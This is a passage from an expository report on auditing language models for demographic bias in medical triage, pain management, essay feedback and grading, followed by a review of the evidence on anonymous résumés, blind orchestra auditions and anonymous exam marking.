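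This does not explain why the Mount Sinai team also found differences for Black patients, but the two audits' results for these patients differ more in size than in direction. In the emergency cases, models more often sent Black patients to urgent care or invasive procedures. In the pain cases, the few differences that remained after the less strict correction were higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. Neither audit found the undertreatment that we would expect from studies of human doctors.

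The type of cue explains little, because Young and Matthews found no significant difference whether they used labels or names. The comparison group may matter more. Young and Matthews compared every identity with a White man, whereas the GPT-5 and gastroenterology studies used a patient with no label. If mentioning any identity made a model more likely to suggest a mental health assessment, every group would differ from the unlabelled patient, even if the model treated all the groups alike.

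The task probably matters too. In the Q-Pain cases, the medical details explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in pain ratings, leaving little for identity to explain. Whether to suggest a mental health assessment is more open to judgement, and only this question, out of four in the gastroenterology study, showed substantial and frequent differences between groups.

However, models do not always treat patients equally in pain cases. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 acute-pain cases with 34 patient descriptions. *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, a short social media summary by the oncologist Yan Leyfman, reports that homeless, Black and LGBTQIA+ patients often received more or stronger opioids. The models also labelled these groups as high risk, which makes the extra opioids harder to justify. In emergency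 cases, by contrast, the three-field audit found no significant effect of names on triage, although its rankings were imprecise.

The attributes tested are therefore the best-supported explanation, and the task probably contributed too. A firmer answer would require testing the same models on both sets of cases in one audit, varying housing and sexuality as well as race and sex.

### When identity should change the answer

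In medicine, unlike hiring, identity can be a good reason to change a decision.

| Attribute | A change that can be good care | A change that would need justification |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A lower starting dose of a sedative for a frail 85-year-old | A longer wait for an older patient with the same heart attack symptoms |
| Sex | A pregnancy test before a scan that uses radiation | A lower pain rating for the same broken leg |
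| Ancestry | A test for an inherited disease that is more common in the patient's family background | A weaker painkiller for the same injury |
| Housing | A longer hospital stay for someone who has nowhere to recover | A psychiatric referral for a sprained ankle |

Race is a more disputed case, because doctors have used it in clinical formulas as a rough substitute for biological differences.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took records from a US emergency department, gave each patient 12 combinations of sex and race, and asked seven models for a triage level. They found differences by sex that were larger in some racial groups. They counted any change in triage level between versions of the same patient as evidence of bias, because the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale, has no separate rules for demographic groups.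 But they acknowledge that sex in particular can justify a different decision, so their results show that the models responded to identity without showing which of those responses were wrong.

The case against the models in the Mount Sinai study is stronger because the researchers compared the models' answers with medical standards. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the differences in those answers did not match what doctors would recommend. Homelessness can be a reason to ask about a patient's mental health, but it does not make a psychiatric assessment necessary in every emergency.

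An answer that stays the same when the patient's identity changes can also be wrong. A model that tells every patient to go home and rest in bed has a change rate of zero, but a homeless patient can't follow that advice. UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o cases, but telling a model to ignore identity altogether could also suppress changes that patients need.

### Judging the changed answers

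Before running the models, an auditor should write down which attributes may affect each decision and in which direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues have such a list and exclude the medically relevant combinations from claims of bias. Deciding in advance prevents the auditor from inventing a medical reason for an awkward result or calling every change discrimination.

Clinicians can then define a range of acceptable actions for each case, without knowing which identity the model will be given. Suppose a homelessness label changes 120 answers out of 1,000. Seventy of the changes add suitable help with housing, 30 switch between two acceptable treatments and 20 delay urgent care. The 12% change rate is then a poor measure of harm. The 20 delays are the most serious, although the auditor would still need to compare them with reruns to find out how many the label caused. The 30 changes between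 acceptable treatments also matter if homeless patients consistently get the less effective one.

This takes more expert time than a hiring audit. Bellibatlu and colleagues planned to use acceptable ranges but had only four in draft. One geriatrician had reviewed them, and two were outside her specialty, so the researchers did not treat the ranges as settled or use them in their results.

Published guidelines can make these judgements more consistent, but they do not cover every decision, and they come from the health system whose disparities the audit is meant to detect. A model could stay within the guidelines and show no difference between groups while undertreating all patients.

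Patient outcomes provide a more independent check. Suppose a model lowers a patient's priority after the auditor adds a psychiatric history. If the real patient soon needed intensive care, the lower priority was probably dangerous. If the patient went home without treatment, it may have been reasonable. But treatment changes outcomes, so a good recovery does not prove that the case was never urgent.

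Having experts check triage levels afterwards can help with that problem. Lee and colleagues had expert-checked levels for a dataset from Korean hospitals, while their US records contained nurses' first assessments, which are more prone to error. They used the Korean data to test accuracy but swapped identities in the US records. Swapping identities in cases with expert-checked levels would show whether a model wrongly makes some groups wait more often than others.

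## Automated grading and feedback when the student's identity changes

Much of a teacher's feedback is written comments, which are harder to code than a doctor's "yes" or "no" recommendation. American school districts are trying out language models that write such comments, and some of these tools connect to systems that hold each student's race, disability status and past marks. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested how that information changes the feedback in *Marked Pedagogies*.

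### The same essay from different students

Tan and colleagues took 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, from the public PERSUADE collection. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped landform on Mars was not made by aliens. The researchers had four models, all from 2024 or earlier, act as an English teacher and comment on passages in each essay. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

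The researchers gave each model the same essay twice, first with no information about its writer and then with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American." They compared feedback for Black, Hispanic and Asian students with feedback for White students, girls with boys, low achievers with high achievers, and unmotivated students with motivated ones. For English learners and students with a learning disability, the comparison was feedback on the unlabelled essay.

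The study used the log-odds ratio to find the words that distinguish two sets of feedback. The odds of a word in a set are its count divided by the count of all other words in that set. The log-odds ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's odds in the two sets, and it is zero if the word is equally common in both.

Rare words cause trouble here. A word that appears three times in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio, though three uses could easily be chance. The method therefore adds a prior, which is a stock of imaginary words shared out according to how common each word is in both sets together. The prior hardly affects common words but steadies the estimates for rare ones:

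δ = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

z = δ / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two sets, A and B are the total word counts of those sets, p is the word's share of the prior, and P is the prior's size. Suppose a model writes 10,000 words of feedback for students labelled Black and 10,000 for students labelled White, and the prior's size is 1,000 words.

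| Word | Count, Black label | Count, White label | Prior | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evidence | 60 | 100 | 8 | −0.47 | −3.01 |
| systemic | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.04 | 1.15 |

"Systemic" has the larger ratio, but its z-score is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, while the z-score for "evidence" is well above it. Tan and colleagues kept words that passed the threshold and appeared at least 30 times, removed words about the essay topics, and listed the 20 strongest that were significant in more than one model. The z-scores probably overstate the certainty somewhat, because the formula assumes each word occurs independently, but a comment that contains "evidence" once is likely to contain it again.

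### More praise and less criticism

| Label | Examples of words that became more common | Examples of words that became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with White) | great, excellent, powerful, experience | specific, evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic (compared with White) | English, vocabulary, cultural, family | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Female (compared with male) | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, explain, claim, data |
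| English learner (compared with no label) | spelling, tense, plural, apostrophe | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Learning disability (compared with no label) | great, let's, shorter, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument, vague |

Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. Some comments were openly stereotyped. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo generated a comment telling one student labelled Black to consider how community service could empower "young Black leaders". By contrast, low achievers received more correction and less praise than high achievers.

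A similar pattern is well documented in human teachers. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which teachers, especially White ones, overpraised the work of minority students and held back criticism for fear of appearing racist.

They also calculated what share of each model's words came from the list for a given label. The share from the "Black" list was 1.0% with no label, 2.9% with the Black label and 1.4% with the White label. Much of the increase with the Black label was inevitable, because they had drawn up the list from the same feedback. The increase with the White label is more informative because it suggests that mentioning any race makes a model write more about identity. An audit that compares Black students only with unlabelled ones would therefore exaggerate the racial difference.

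The exact words also depended on the assignment. The two essay topics shared only 24% to 38% of their top words for race and sex, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation. However, many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the effects were weaker, less consistent and often noisy. This fits earlier evidence that models recognise race much less reliably from a name than from a stated label. An audit that used only names could therefore miss most of the effect that occurs when a school's software passes the student's record to the model.

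### Why an impact ratio misses this harm

Every student in the test received feedback, so the selection rate is 100% for every group and the impact ratio is 1.0. Adding a mark would not necessarily reveal unequal feedback, because two students can both get four out of six when only one of them learns how to get five. Counting positive comments as the favourable outcome would be worse, because an auditor would conclude that Black students had the advantage.

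An auditor can still turn feedback into something countable, such as whether it includes at least one comment on the student's reasoning. If 80% of essays with a White label get such a comment and 56% of those with a Black label do, the ratio is 0.7. But someone first has to decide that comments on reasoning matter most. Comparing the words used in feedback is a good way to find out what to count, though it measures harm poorly. Tan and colleagues did not test whether students who received the gentler feedback wrote worse second drafts, which is the outcome a school would care about.

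### Gendered words and stated gender

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 real student essays that contained gendered words. In 300 essays they changed male words to female ones, such as "cowboys" to "cowgirls", and in the other 300 they did the reverse. In a second experiment they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the writer was John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed one. They then converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the lists for different versions.

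Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models. The reverse change had no significant effect on the main measure in any of them. Du and colleagues describe the shift as gender bias, but it was small. For GPT-5 mini, the distance was 0.009 above what chance would produce, while the average distance between two runs on unchanged essays was 0.161. Some shift is also expected when comments repeat the essay's own words, although this does not explain why only one direction had a significant effect. The changed words described people in the essay, who were often not the student.

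The second experiment bears more directly on how models treat girls and boys. Stated gender made no detectable difference in Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. It had a small effect in GPT-5 mini (0.20 standard deviations), a medium one in GPT-4o mini (0.62) and a large one in Llama 3 8B (1.19).

A distance can show that feedback changed but not that it got worse, so Du and colleagues also read samples. They found that comments to girls were more enthusiastic and gave more direct orders, while comments to boys made more suggestions that left the choice to the student. The difference was less striking on their measure of support for the student's own choices. GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for Alex, the gender-neutral student, so if anyone was at a disadvantage, it was Alex.

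### Writing style and the mark

Most students do not tell grading software about their background, but their writing reveals some of it. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether writing style alone changes a mark. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with non-native phrasing. One informal algebra answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

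Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, marked the 60 originals and the 180 rewritten answers from 1 to 10. The instructions were to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English, but the models still marked essays down for them.

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
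| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. Programming answers lost almost no points. In mathematics, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the study's 18 comparisons.

Jadhav and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the marking is. A model can check that x = 4 whatever words surround it, but it has to judge an essay as a whole. That is plausible, though both models gave nearly all the mathematics answers close to full marks, which left little room for style to affect the score. It is also harder to change an essay's style without changing its content, since slang can make a claim vaguer, and the researchers did not report what marks human examiners would have given the rewritten essays. Still,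 a penalty of almost two points out of ten is large for a model told to ignore style, and a school should not rely on such an instruction without testing it.

### Marks for real essays

The largest audit by first language is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for university applicants, with 1,100 essays by native speakers of each of 11 languages. He scored them with a version of Google's Gemma 3 that he had trained on 480 other essays. Trained human raters had already placed every essay in a low, medium or high band, so Gayed could compare error rates as well as average marks.

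The model marked down 48% of the essays by Japanese speakers that the raters had placed in the high band, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. These are the false-negative rates defined earlier. The model also placed 52% of low-band essays by speakers of European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Within each band, the European group scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale.

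The bands are wide, however, which makes the result hard to interpret. The raters placed 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of Japanese speakers' essays. A group with so many strong writers probably also has more essays near the top of the band, and an accurate model would score those higher. Gayed acknowledges that he cannot separate this from bias with his data. The raters' exact scores would settle much of the question, but the public data contain only the bands. Gayed did find that the training essays were an unlikely cause, since Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them but the model's scores for the two groups moved in opposite directions.

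Results for school essays are more mixed. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark about 5,600 PERSUADE essays. In separate sessions, it guessed each writer's gender and whether English was their first language. Gender made little difference to the accuracy of the marks. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's marking errors were 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones when it correctly guessed their first language, but slightly smaller for non-native writers when it did not.

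This does not show that recognising a non-native writer causes the errors. The writers GPT-4o recognised probably had the most unusual English, which could make their essays harder to mark even if it had not recognised them. GPT-4o was also worse at telling native from non-native writers than its average accuracy of 82% suggests. About 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always guessing "native" would have been more accurate. GPT-4o clearly beat that guess only on the one topic where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

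There is much less evidence on how a student's stated race affects marks. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) gave ChatGPT a third-grader's story in May 2024 and asked for a score from 0 to 2. ChatGPT gave the story 1 when the prompt described the student as White and 0 when it described the student as Black. This was a single pair of prompts, each run once, so the difference could be noise.

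*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, by changing the name in a text's filename. The models marked the writing in four of Popov's own texts, 152 times for each text and filename. On average, a text "from Chen" scored at most 0.05 points out of 10 below the same text "from Sergey". But Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more on one text and 0.35 less on another, and these gaps are far too large to be chance. The name could therefore affect the mark of a student who submits one essay, even though the average gap is near zero. The test compares only two names, so it shows that a name can affect a mark, but not how models treat Asian students.

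Popov also found that the effect of a filename label varied with how the text reached the model. Adding Claude's name to the filename raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's mark for one text by about 0.7 points when the text was part of the prompt. In a small check with uploaded files, the same label lowered the mark by about 0.3 points.

University admissions are closer to hiring because each applicant is accepted or rejected, so an impact ratio makes sense. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 30,000 invented applicant profiles. Among applicants with the same academic record, the models consistently favoured those from poorer backgrounds, and favoured them more when they had to explain their decisions. Whether this is an error depends on the university. One that takes disadvantage into account would want some such preference, but would want to set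 the size itself.

### When language is part of what is assessed

Whether a penalty for dialect or non-native phrasing is biased depends on what the mark is supposed to measure. Consider this short argument:

> School should start later. Students is sleeping more, so they are learning more. Some people say the buses cost too much, but the town is already paying for empty buses.

Suppose a student's essay makes a claim, gives a reason, raises an objection and answers it, but says "students is sleeping more" instead of "students would sleep more". An examiner marking the reasoning should give it the same mark as a version in standard English, because the two phrases are equally easy to understand. If the examiner is marking written English, the essay should lose marks for the agreement error and the unidiomatic tense.

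"Students be tired" is correct in African American Vernacular English, but a grader can still deduct marks for it in an exam that tests formal Standard English, as for slang. It would be wrong to treat the phrase as a sign of confused thinking, or to deduct more for it than for an equally informal phrase from another group. In a short story or dialogue, it may deserve no deduction.

Marking schemes often mix reasoning and language. Many award a single mark for the whole essay, and some include clarity, which involves both. A reasonable test for clarity is whether a reader who knows the dialect, or is used to non-native English, can tell what the student means. If the phrasing has two possible meanings and the argument works with only one, the examiner has a reason to deduct marks for reasoning too.

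Marking reasoning and English separately makes an audit possible. Suppose the standard version of an essay gets 8 out of 10 for each, and the non-native version gets 8 for reasoning and 5 for English. The model has penalised only the language. If the non-native version instead gets 6 and 5, the model has also taken two marks off for reasoning, although the argument has not changed. An auditor who sees only the totals of 16, 13 and 11 cannot tell how much of either drop is legitimate. With separate marks, the auditor can run an equivalence test on the reasoning mark and ask examiners to set an acceptable range for the English mark in advance.

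This distinction also helps in judging the studies. Jadhav and colleagues told the models to ignore style, so the penalties went against the instructions. TOEFL is meant to test English, so weaker English should get a lower mark there, but it is unclear whether the model deducts more than the raters would. In the feedback study, comments on verb tenses may be what an English learner needs, but the essay and its errors were the same with and without the label, and the grammar comments left less room for comments on the argument. Grammar comments are harder to justify for students labelled Hispanic, because ethnicity is poor evidence of how well someone writes English and the model had the essay to judge from.

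### Attributes that a school has to know

Under US law, an employer generally may not ask about a disability before making a job offer. But public schools have to look for students with disabilities and students who need help with English, because treating these students like everyone else can shut them out, as when a blind student is given a printed exam.

Several federal laws create these duties:

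- The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires public schools to find and evaluate children with disabilities. Each eligible child gets an individualised education programme (IEP), a written plan of goals, teaching and support.
- Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 ban disability discrimination and require reasonable adjustments, such as extra time, including for many students who do not qualify for an IEP.
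- Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco's schools had violated federal law by giving Chinese-speaking students no help with English.
- The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers.

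The ADA's rules for private exam providers make the same distinction as the example about school starting times. Results should reflect what the exam is meant to measure and not a student's impaired sight, hearing, speech or manual skills, unless the exam is meant to measure those skills. Software that reads questions aloud is therefore a fair adjustment in a history exam but could defeat the purpose of a test of reading print.

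School staff who arrange extra time need to know about a student's disability, but a person or model marking the finished script usually does not. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally allows only staff with a legitimate educational reason to see student records without consent. Hiding the student's name from the marker is therefore compatible with these laws.

Some adjustments for students with disabilities do change the marking. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), a test of automated marking for Austria's school-leaving exam, concludes that a grading system should not favour a gender or social background but has to apply the special criteria that exist for these students. It is safest then to give the model the adjustment without the diagnosis. An auditor can check whether the model followed an instruction such as "Do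 not deduct marks for spelling". A statement such as "The student has a learning disability" doesn't specify how the marking should change, and the models that Tan and colleagues tested responded to it by asking for shorter and simpler sentences.

An auditor has to treat each attribute separately. An IEP, for example, should depend on the child's disability and not on race. Hardy had an AI assistant write 69 plans for an invented child described as Black, Hispanic or White. It proposed small-group or one-to-one mathematics teaching in 81% of the plans for a White child, 43% for a Hispanic child and 28% for a Black child. It included timers to keep the child on task in 48% of the plans for a Black child and 10% of those for a White child. Hardy deliberately gave the assistant little information, so a teacher who described the child's needs in detail might get more similar plans. But the law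 requires an IEP to be individual, so a tool that fills gaps in it with assumptions about race is a risk.

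## Anonymous job applications and anonymous exams

Employers, orchestras and universities hid names from human decision makers long before anyone deleted them from a prompt, and researchers have found mixed effects. Anonymity appears to have helped women in Stockholm University's exams, but it reduced the chances of minority job seekers in France.

### Job applications in France and Australia

In 2006 France passed a law that made anonymous résumés compulsory for firms with more than 50 employees, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. In 2009 the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, offered firms anonymous résumés as an option instead. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a randomised trial that used this scheme.

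J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the three economists' research centre, describes the design. Pôle Emploi invited firms that had asked it to screen applicants for a job lasting more than three months, and 62% agreed to take part. An agent first picked suitable applicants for each vacancy. The researchers then randomly assigned each vacancy, with all its applicants, to either ordinary or anonymous résumés. The anonymous résumés omitted the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children.

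The researchers followed 1,268 candidates for 598 vacancies. They defined minority candidates as those who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other candidates when firms saw names, and 13 points lower when they did not. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity changed who got them.

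The likely reason is the kind of firm that volunteered. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, volunteer firms that still saw names were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms that had declined to take part. They also seemed more willing to overlook gaps in minority candidates' work histories, where such gaps were more common. Recruiters reading anonymous résumés saw the gaps but not the minority background that might have led them to excuse them.

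The trial therefore provides little evidence about a compulsory scheme, which would also cover the firms that declined to take part. Those firms interviewed fewer minority candidates to begin with, so anonymity might have helped there. The government still abandoned the policy in 2015, after a working group pointed to the trial's results and to the cost and difficulty of anonymising résumés.

*Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test in the Australian public service, where women held 59% of all jobs but 43% of senior executive ones. More than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies each shortlisted five of 16 invented candidates for a management post. One group saw CVs labelled only with a number. Two other groups saw the same CVs with names, half men's and half women's, and the researchers swapped the sexes between these groups, so that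 Gary Richards in one was Wendy Richards in the other. They could then compare how each CV fared under a man's name, a woman's name and no name.

Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV with a number, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist it with a man's name. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Five of 16 candidates made the shortlist, so the average chance was 31%, and a relative increase of 2.9% raises it to about 32%. Showing names increased the chance more for minority women (8.6%) and minority men (5.8%), and most for an Indigenous woman (22.2%), the only individual minority candidate for whom the difference was significant. The results also varied between agencies, and some agencies showed no clear preference.

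Hiscox and colleagues warn that anonymous applications could set back efforts to promote diversity in the service. But their reviewers had volunteered and knew they were taking part in a study, not filling a real post. A later survey found that other staff at the same level held similar views on diversity, and leaving out the few reviewers who guessed the study's purpose did not change the results. Neither check can show how the reviewers would have behaved with a real vacancy. The French trial is stronger on this point because its firms were hiring for real jobs.

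Anonymity removed an advantage in two trials, but this does not prove that it usually does. IZA's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of field experiments in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, concludes that anonymous applications can lower some barriers for disadvantaged groups but cannot prevent every form of discrimination.

### Musicians behind a screen

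Supporters of anonymous hiring most often cite orchestras. Until about 1980, women made up no more than 12% of the players in any of the five highest-ranked American orchestras. During the 1970s and 1980s, most major orchestras began to hold at least one audition round behind a screen. Some also laid carpet on the stage, because footsteps could reveal a candidate's sex.

Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records from eight orchestras. They compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen to control for differences in ability that stay constant over time. The screen's effect on women's chances relative to men's varied widely between rounds.

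| Audition round | Effect on women's chances of advancing, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | +11.1 | 6.7 |
| Preliminary, followed by a semifinal | −2.5 | 25.1 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 |

None of these effects is two standard errors from zero. The largest depends on a few events. Among musicians who had played in finals under both conditions, women won 4 of 17 times behind a screen and 2 of 23 times without one.

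The best-known number comes from a working paper with the same title, in which Goldin and Rouse (1997) reported that the screen made women 50% more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds. This roughly matches the raw figures in the later paper, where women who had auditioned both ways advanced from preliminaries with no semifinal 28.6% of the time with a screen and 19.3% without one. According to Reason, an American magazine, the statistician Andrew Gelman had trouble finding the 50% in the published results and objected to giving so much weight to estimates with such large standard errors.

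*Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, an online critique, goes further and argues that the study contains no significant evidence that screens helped women. The lowest p-value in the main results is 0.042, for the finals, and correcting for eight tests raises it to about a third. That correction is rather harsh, because the eight tests are four rounds analysed with and without extra controls, but correcting for four tests still gives 0.17.

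The critique also points out that men did relatively better behind the screen when all candidates are compared, not just those who auditioned both with and without a screen. Goldin and Rouse thought screens might have attracted weaker female candidates, which would explain the reversal, but they could not confirm this from their data. They suggested the semifinal result might reflect juries deliberately advancing women, which a jury can do only if it knows which candidates are women.

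Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large standard errors and the contrary semifinal result, but judged that the evidence overall favoured the screen. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) extended their work and found that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing blind auditions. Screens may well have helped, but Goldin and Rouse's study is too imprecise to show by how much, and it should not serve as proof that hiding identity works in general.

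### Stockholm University's anonymous exams

A grading reform at Stockholm University provides a much larger test. From autumn 2009, the university hid students' names from the people marking standard written exams, but markers still knew whose theses, laboratory work and presentations they were grading. In *The effect of an anonymous grading reform*, Jansson and Tyrefors (2025) analysed 1,830,461 graded activities from 2005 to 2013. They converted grades to standard deviations so that they could combine results from the university's different grading scales.

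A simple comparison of women's exam marks before and after the reform would be misleading, because the students or the exams may have changed. Comparing women with men removes changes that affected both sexes equally. But women's marks might have shifted relative to men's for some other reason, so Jansson and Tyrefors also used the work that stayed non-anonymous as a comparison. This is a triple difference, between women and men, before and after the reform, and exams and other work. If G is women's average mark minus men's, the effect of anonymity is:

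effect = (G in exams after − G in exams before) − (G in other work after − G in other work before)

The coefficients of their simplest model give the four values of G, in standard deviations.

| Women's lead over men | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exams | 0.133 | 0.127 | −0.006 |
| Theses, laboratory work and presentations | 0.110 | 0.064 | −0.046 |

The effect is −0.006 − (−0.046), or 0.040. Controlling for students' age, the size of the course in credits and similar factors reduces it to 0.035, with a standard error of 0.011. If exam marks had a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, an effect of 0.035 would be about half a point.

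Women's lead in exams therefore hardly changed. The estimated gain comes from the fall in their lead in other work and the assumption that their exam lead would have fallen just as much without anonymity. If something else reduced women's lead only in theses, such as a new way of supervising them, the estimate would wrongly include its effect. Jansson and Tyrefors compared the trends in exams and other work before 2009 and found no significant difference. That makes the assumption plausible, though it cannot rule out a change that coincided with the reform.

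The gain was concentrated in courses with fewer than 100 participants, where it was 0.060 standard deviations. In larger courses the estimate was −0.020, which could be due to chance. Teachers on small courses are more likely to know their students, so they can infer more from a name.

In departments where most teachers were men, women gained 0.042. Where most teachers were women, the estimate was −0.036, which is only weak evidence that women lost. The two estimates differ more clearly from each other, by about three standard errors if they are independent. Jansson and Tyrefors see this as consistent with teachers favouring students of their own sex. However, they knew which sex was in the majority in each department, but not who had marked each script. Departments with mostly male teachers also tend to teach different subjects, so the pattern may have another cause.

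### Other studies of anonymous marking

Jansson and Tyrefors report that their earlier study of the same reform (2022), which found a gain for women, conflicts with a study by Bygren (2020), and that both covered only part of the university. Bygren looked at students' chances of failing, passing or getting a distinction. Jansson and Tyrefors got much the same results when they switched to these outcomes, so the choice of measure probably does not explain the disagreement, but the choice of departments and courses might.

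Danish evidence suggests that names make little difference to exam grades. *Gender Discrimination in Exam Grading?* (Rangvid, 2019) reports a natural experiment covering a full cohort of students, in which some exams were marked blind for reasons outside the students' control, and a field experiment in which markers scored the same papers with and without names. Neither showed a systematic bias for or against boys. Marking the same paper twice is the closest that a study of human examiners comes to a counterfactual audit, because the answers are identical in both conditions.

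In schools, blind marking has more often favoured boys. Jansson and Tyrefors cite several studies, including research on Swedish schools, in which boys did worse when the marker knew who they were. Many such studies compare teachers' marks with anonymous exam results, but the two may not measure the same thing. A teacher's mark can reflect a year of homework and effort, while the exam covers a few hours. If girls do more homework, they can get higher marks even from a teacher who treats everyone alike. The Danish field experiment avoids this problem, which is a reason to give it more weight.

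### Removing favours as well as penalties

These results are easier to reconcile if we think of anonymity as removing whatever response a name would have caused. A group gains if decision makers had been marking it down and loses if they had been helping it. If some marked it down and others helped it, the outcome depends on which effect was larger.

Suppose 60 of 100 firms reduce a minority applicant's chance of an interview by 10 percentage points, and the other 40 raise it by 20. Minority applicants then gain an average of 2 points from being identifiable, which they lose if every firm hides names. If only the 40 favourable firms volunteer to hide names, as may have happened in France, minority applicants lose 20 points at those firms and keep their 10-point disadvantage at the other 60. Even in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, where White names had a clear advantage overall, some employers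 favoured the Black applicants.

The same reasoning applies to language models. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black names, so deleting names would probably remove that advantage. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the employer considers the advantage fair, which cannot be determined from an impact ratio.

Anonymity can also hide context. A two-year gap on a résumé may mean that nobody wanted to hire the applicant, or that the applicant was ill or caring for a child. Past discrimination can also cause gaps, so they are weaker evidence about a minority applicant's ability, and an employer who takes this into account judges more accurately. The French data do not show whether firms were making this allowance or simply wanted to hire more minority candidates. An employer could let applicants explain gaps on an anonymous form, but the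 explanation might reveal who they are.

In education, a name lets a teacher compare a piece of work with the student's earlier work. A teacher who remembers that a student could barely write a paragraph in September can see from an essay in May how much the student has improved. This knowledge helps with feedback and lesson planning, but it should not affect the mark in a final exam that certifies what students can do.

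Whether hiding names lowers the quality of decisions depends on how informative the names were. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes Haruka Uchida's test of this at a computational neuroscience conference. Each of 657 submissions went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not, with all 245 reviewers assigned at random. Anonymity essentially eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers but had no significant effect on the gap between men and women.

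Anonymous scores predicted citations and publications over the next five years as accurately as scores from reviewers who had seen names. This is a fairly demanding test, because well-known researchers may attract more citations for work of the same quality, which would favour the reviewers who saw names. Uchida also asked reviewers what they expected of each submission. They underestimated the quality of students' papers and expected students to give worse talks. Anonymity corrects the misjudgement of papers, but it may hide relevant information about talks, since a conference also has to choose speakers.

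### Why exams suit anonymity

Anonymity is safer for marking written exams than for most decisions. All students answer the same questions, and the mark is supposed to describe only their answers, so the examiner has nearly all the relevant evidence without knowing who wrote them. An orchestral audition is similar, because candidates know most of the music in advance and the jury can judge their playing by ear. A résumé gives an employer much less of the relevant evidence. It reflects past opportunities as well as abilities, and the employer has to guess how the applicant will perform in a different job.

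An anonymous job application usually leads to an interview at which the employer meets the candidate, so any bias can return at that stage. An exam mark can be based on the script alone, so the marker doesn't have to meet the student.

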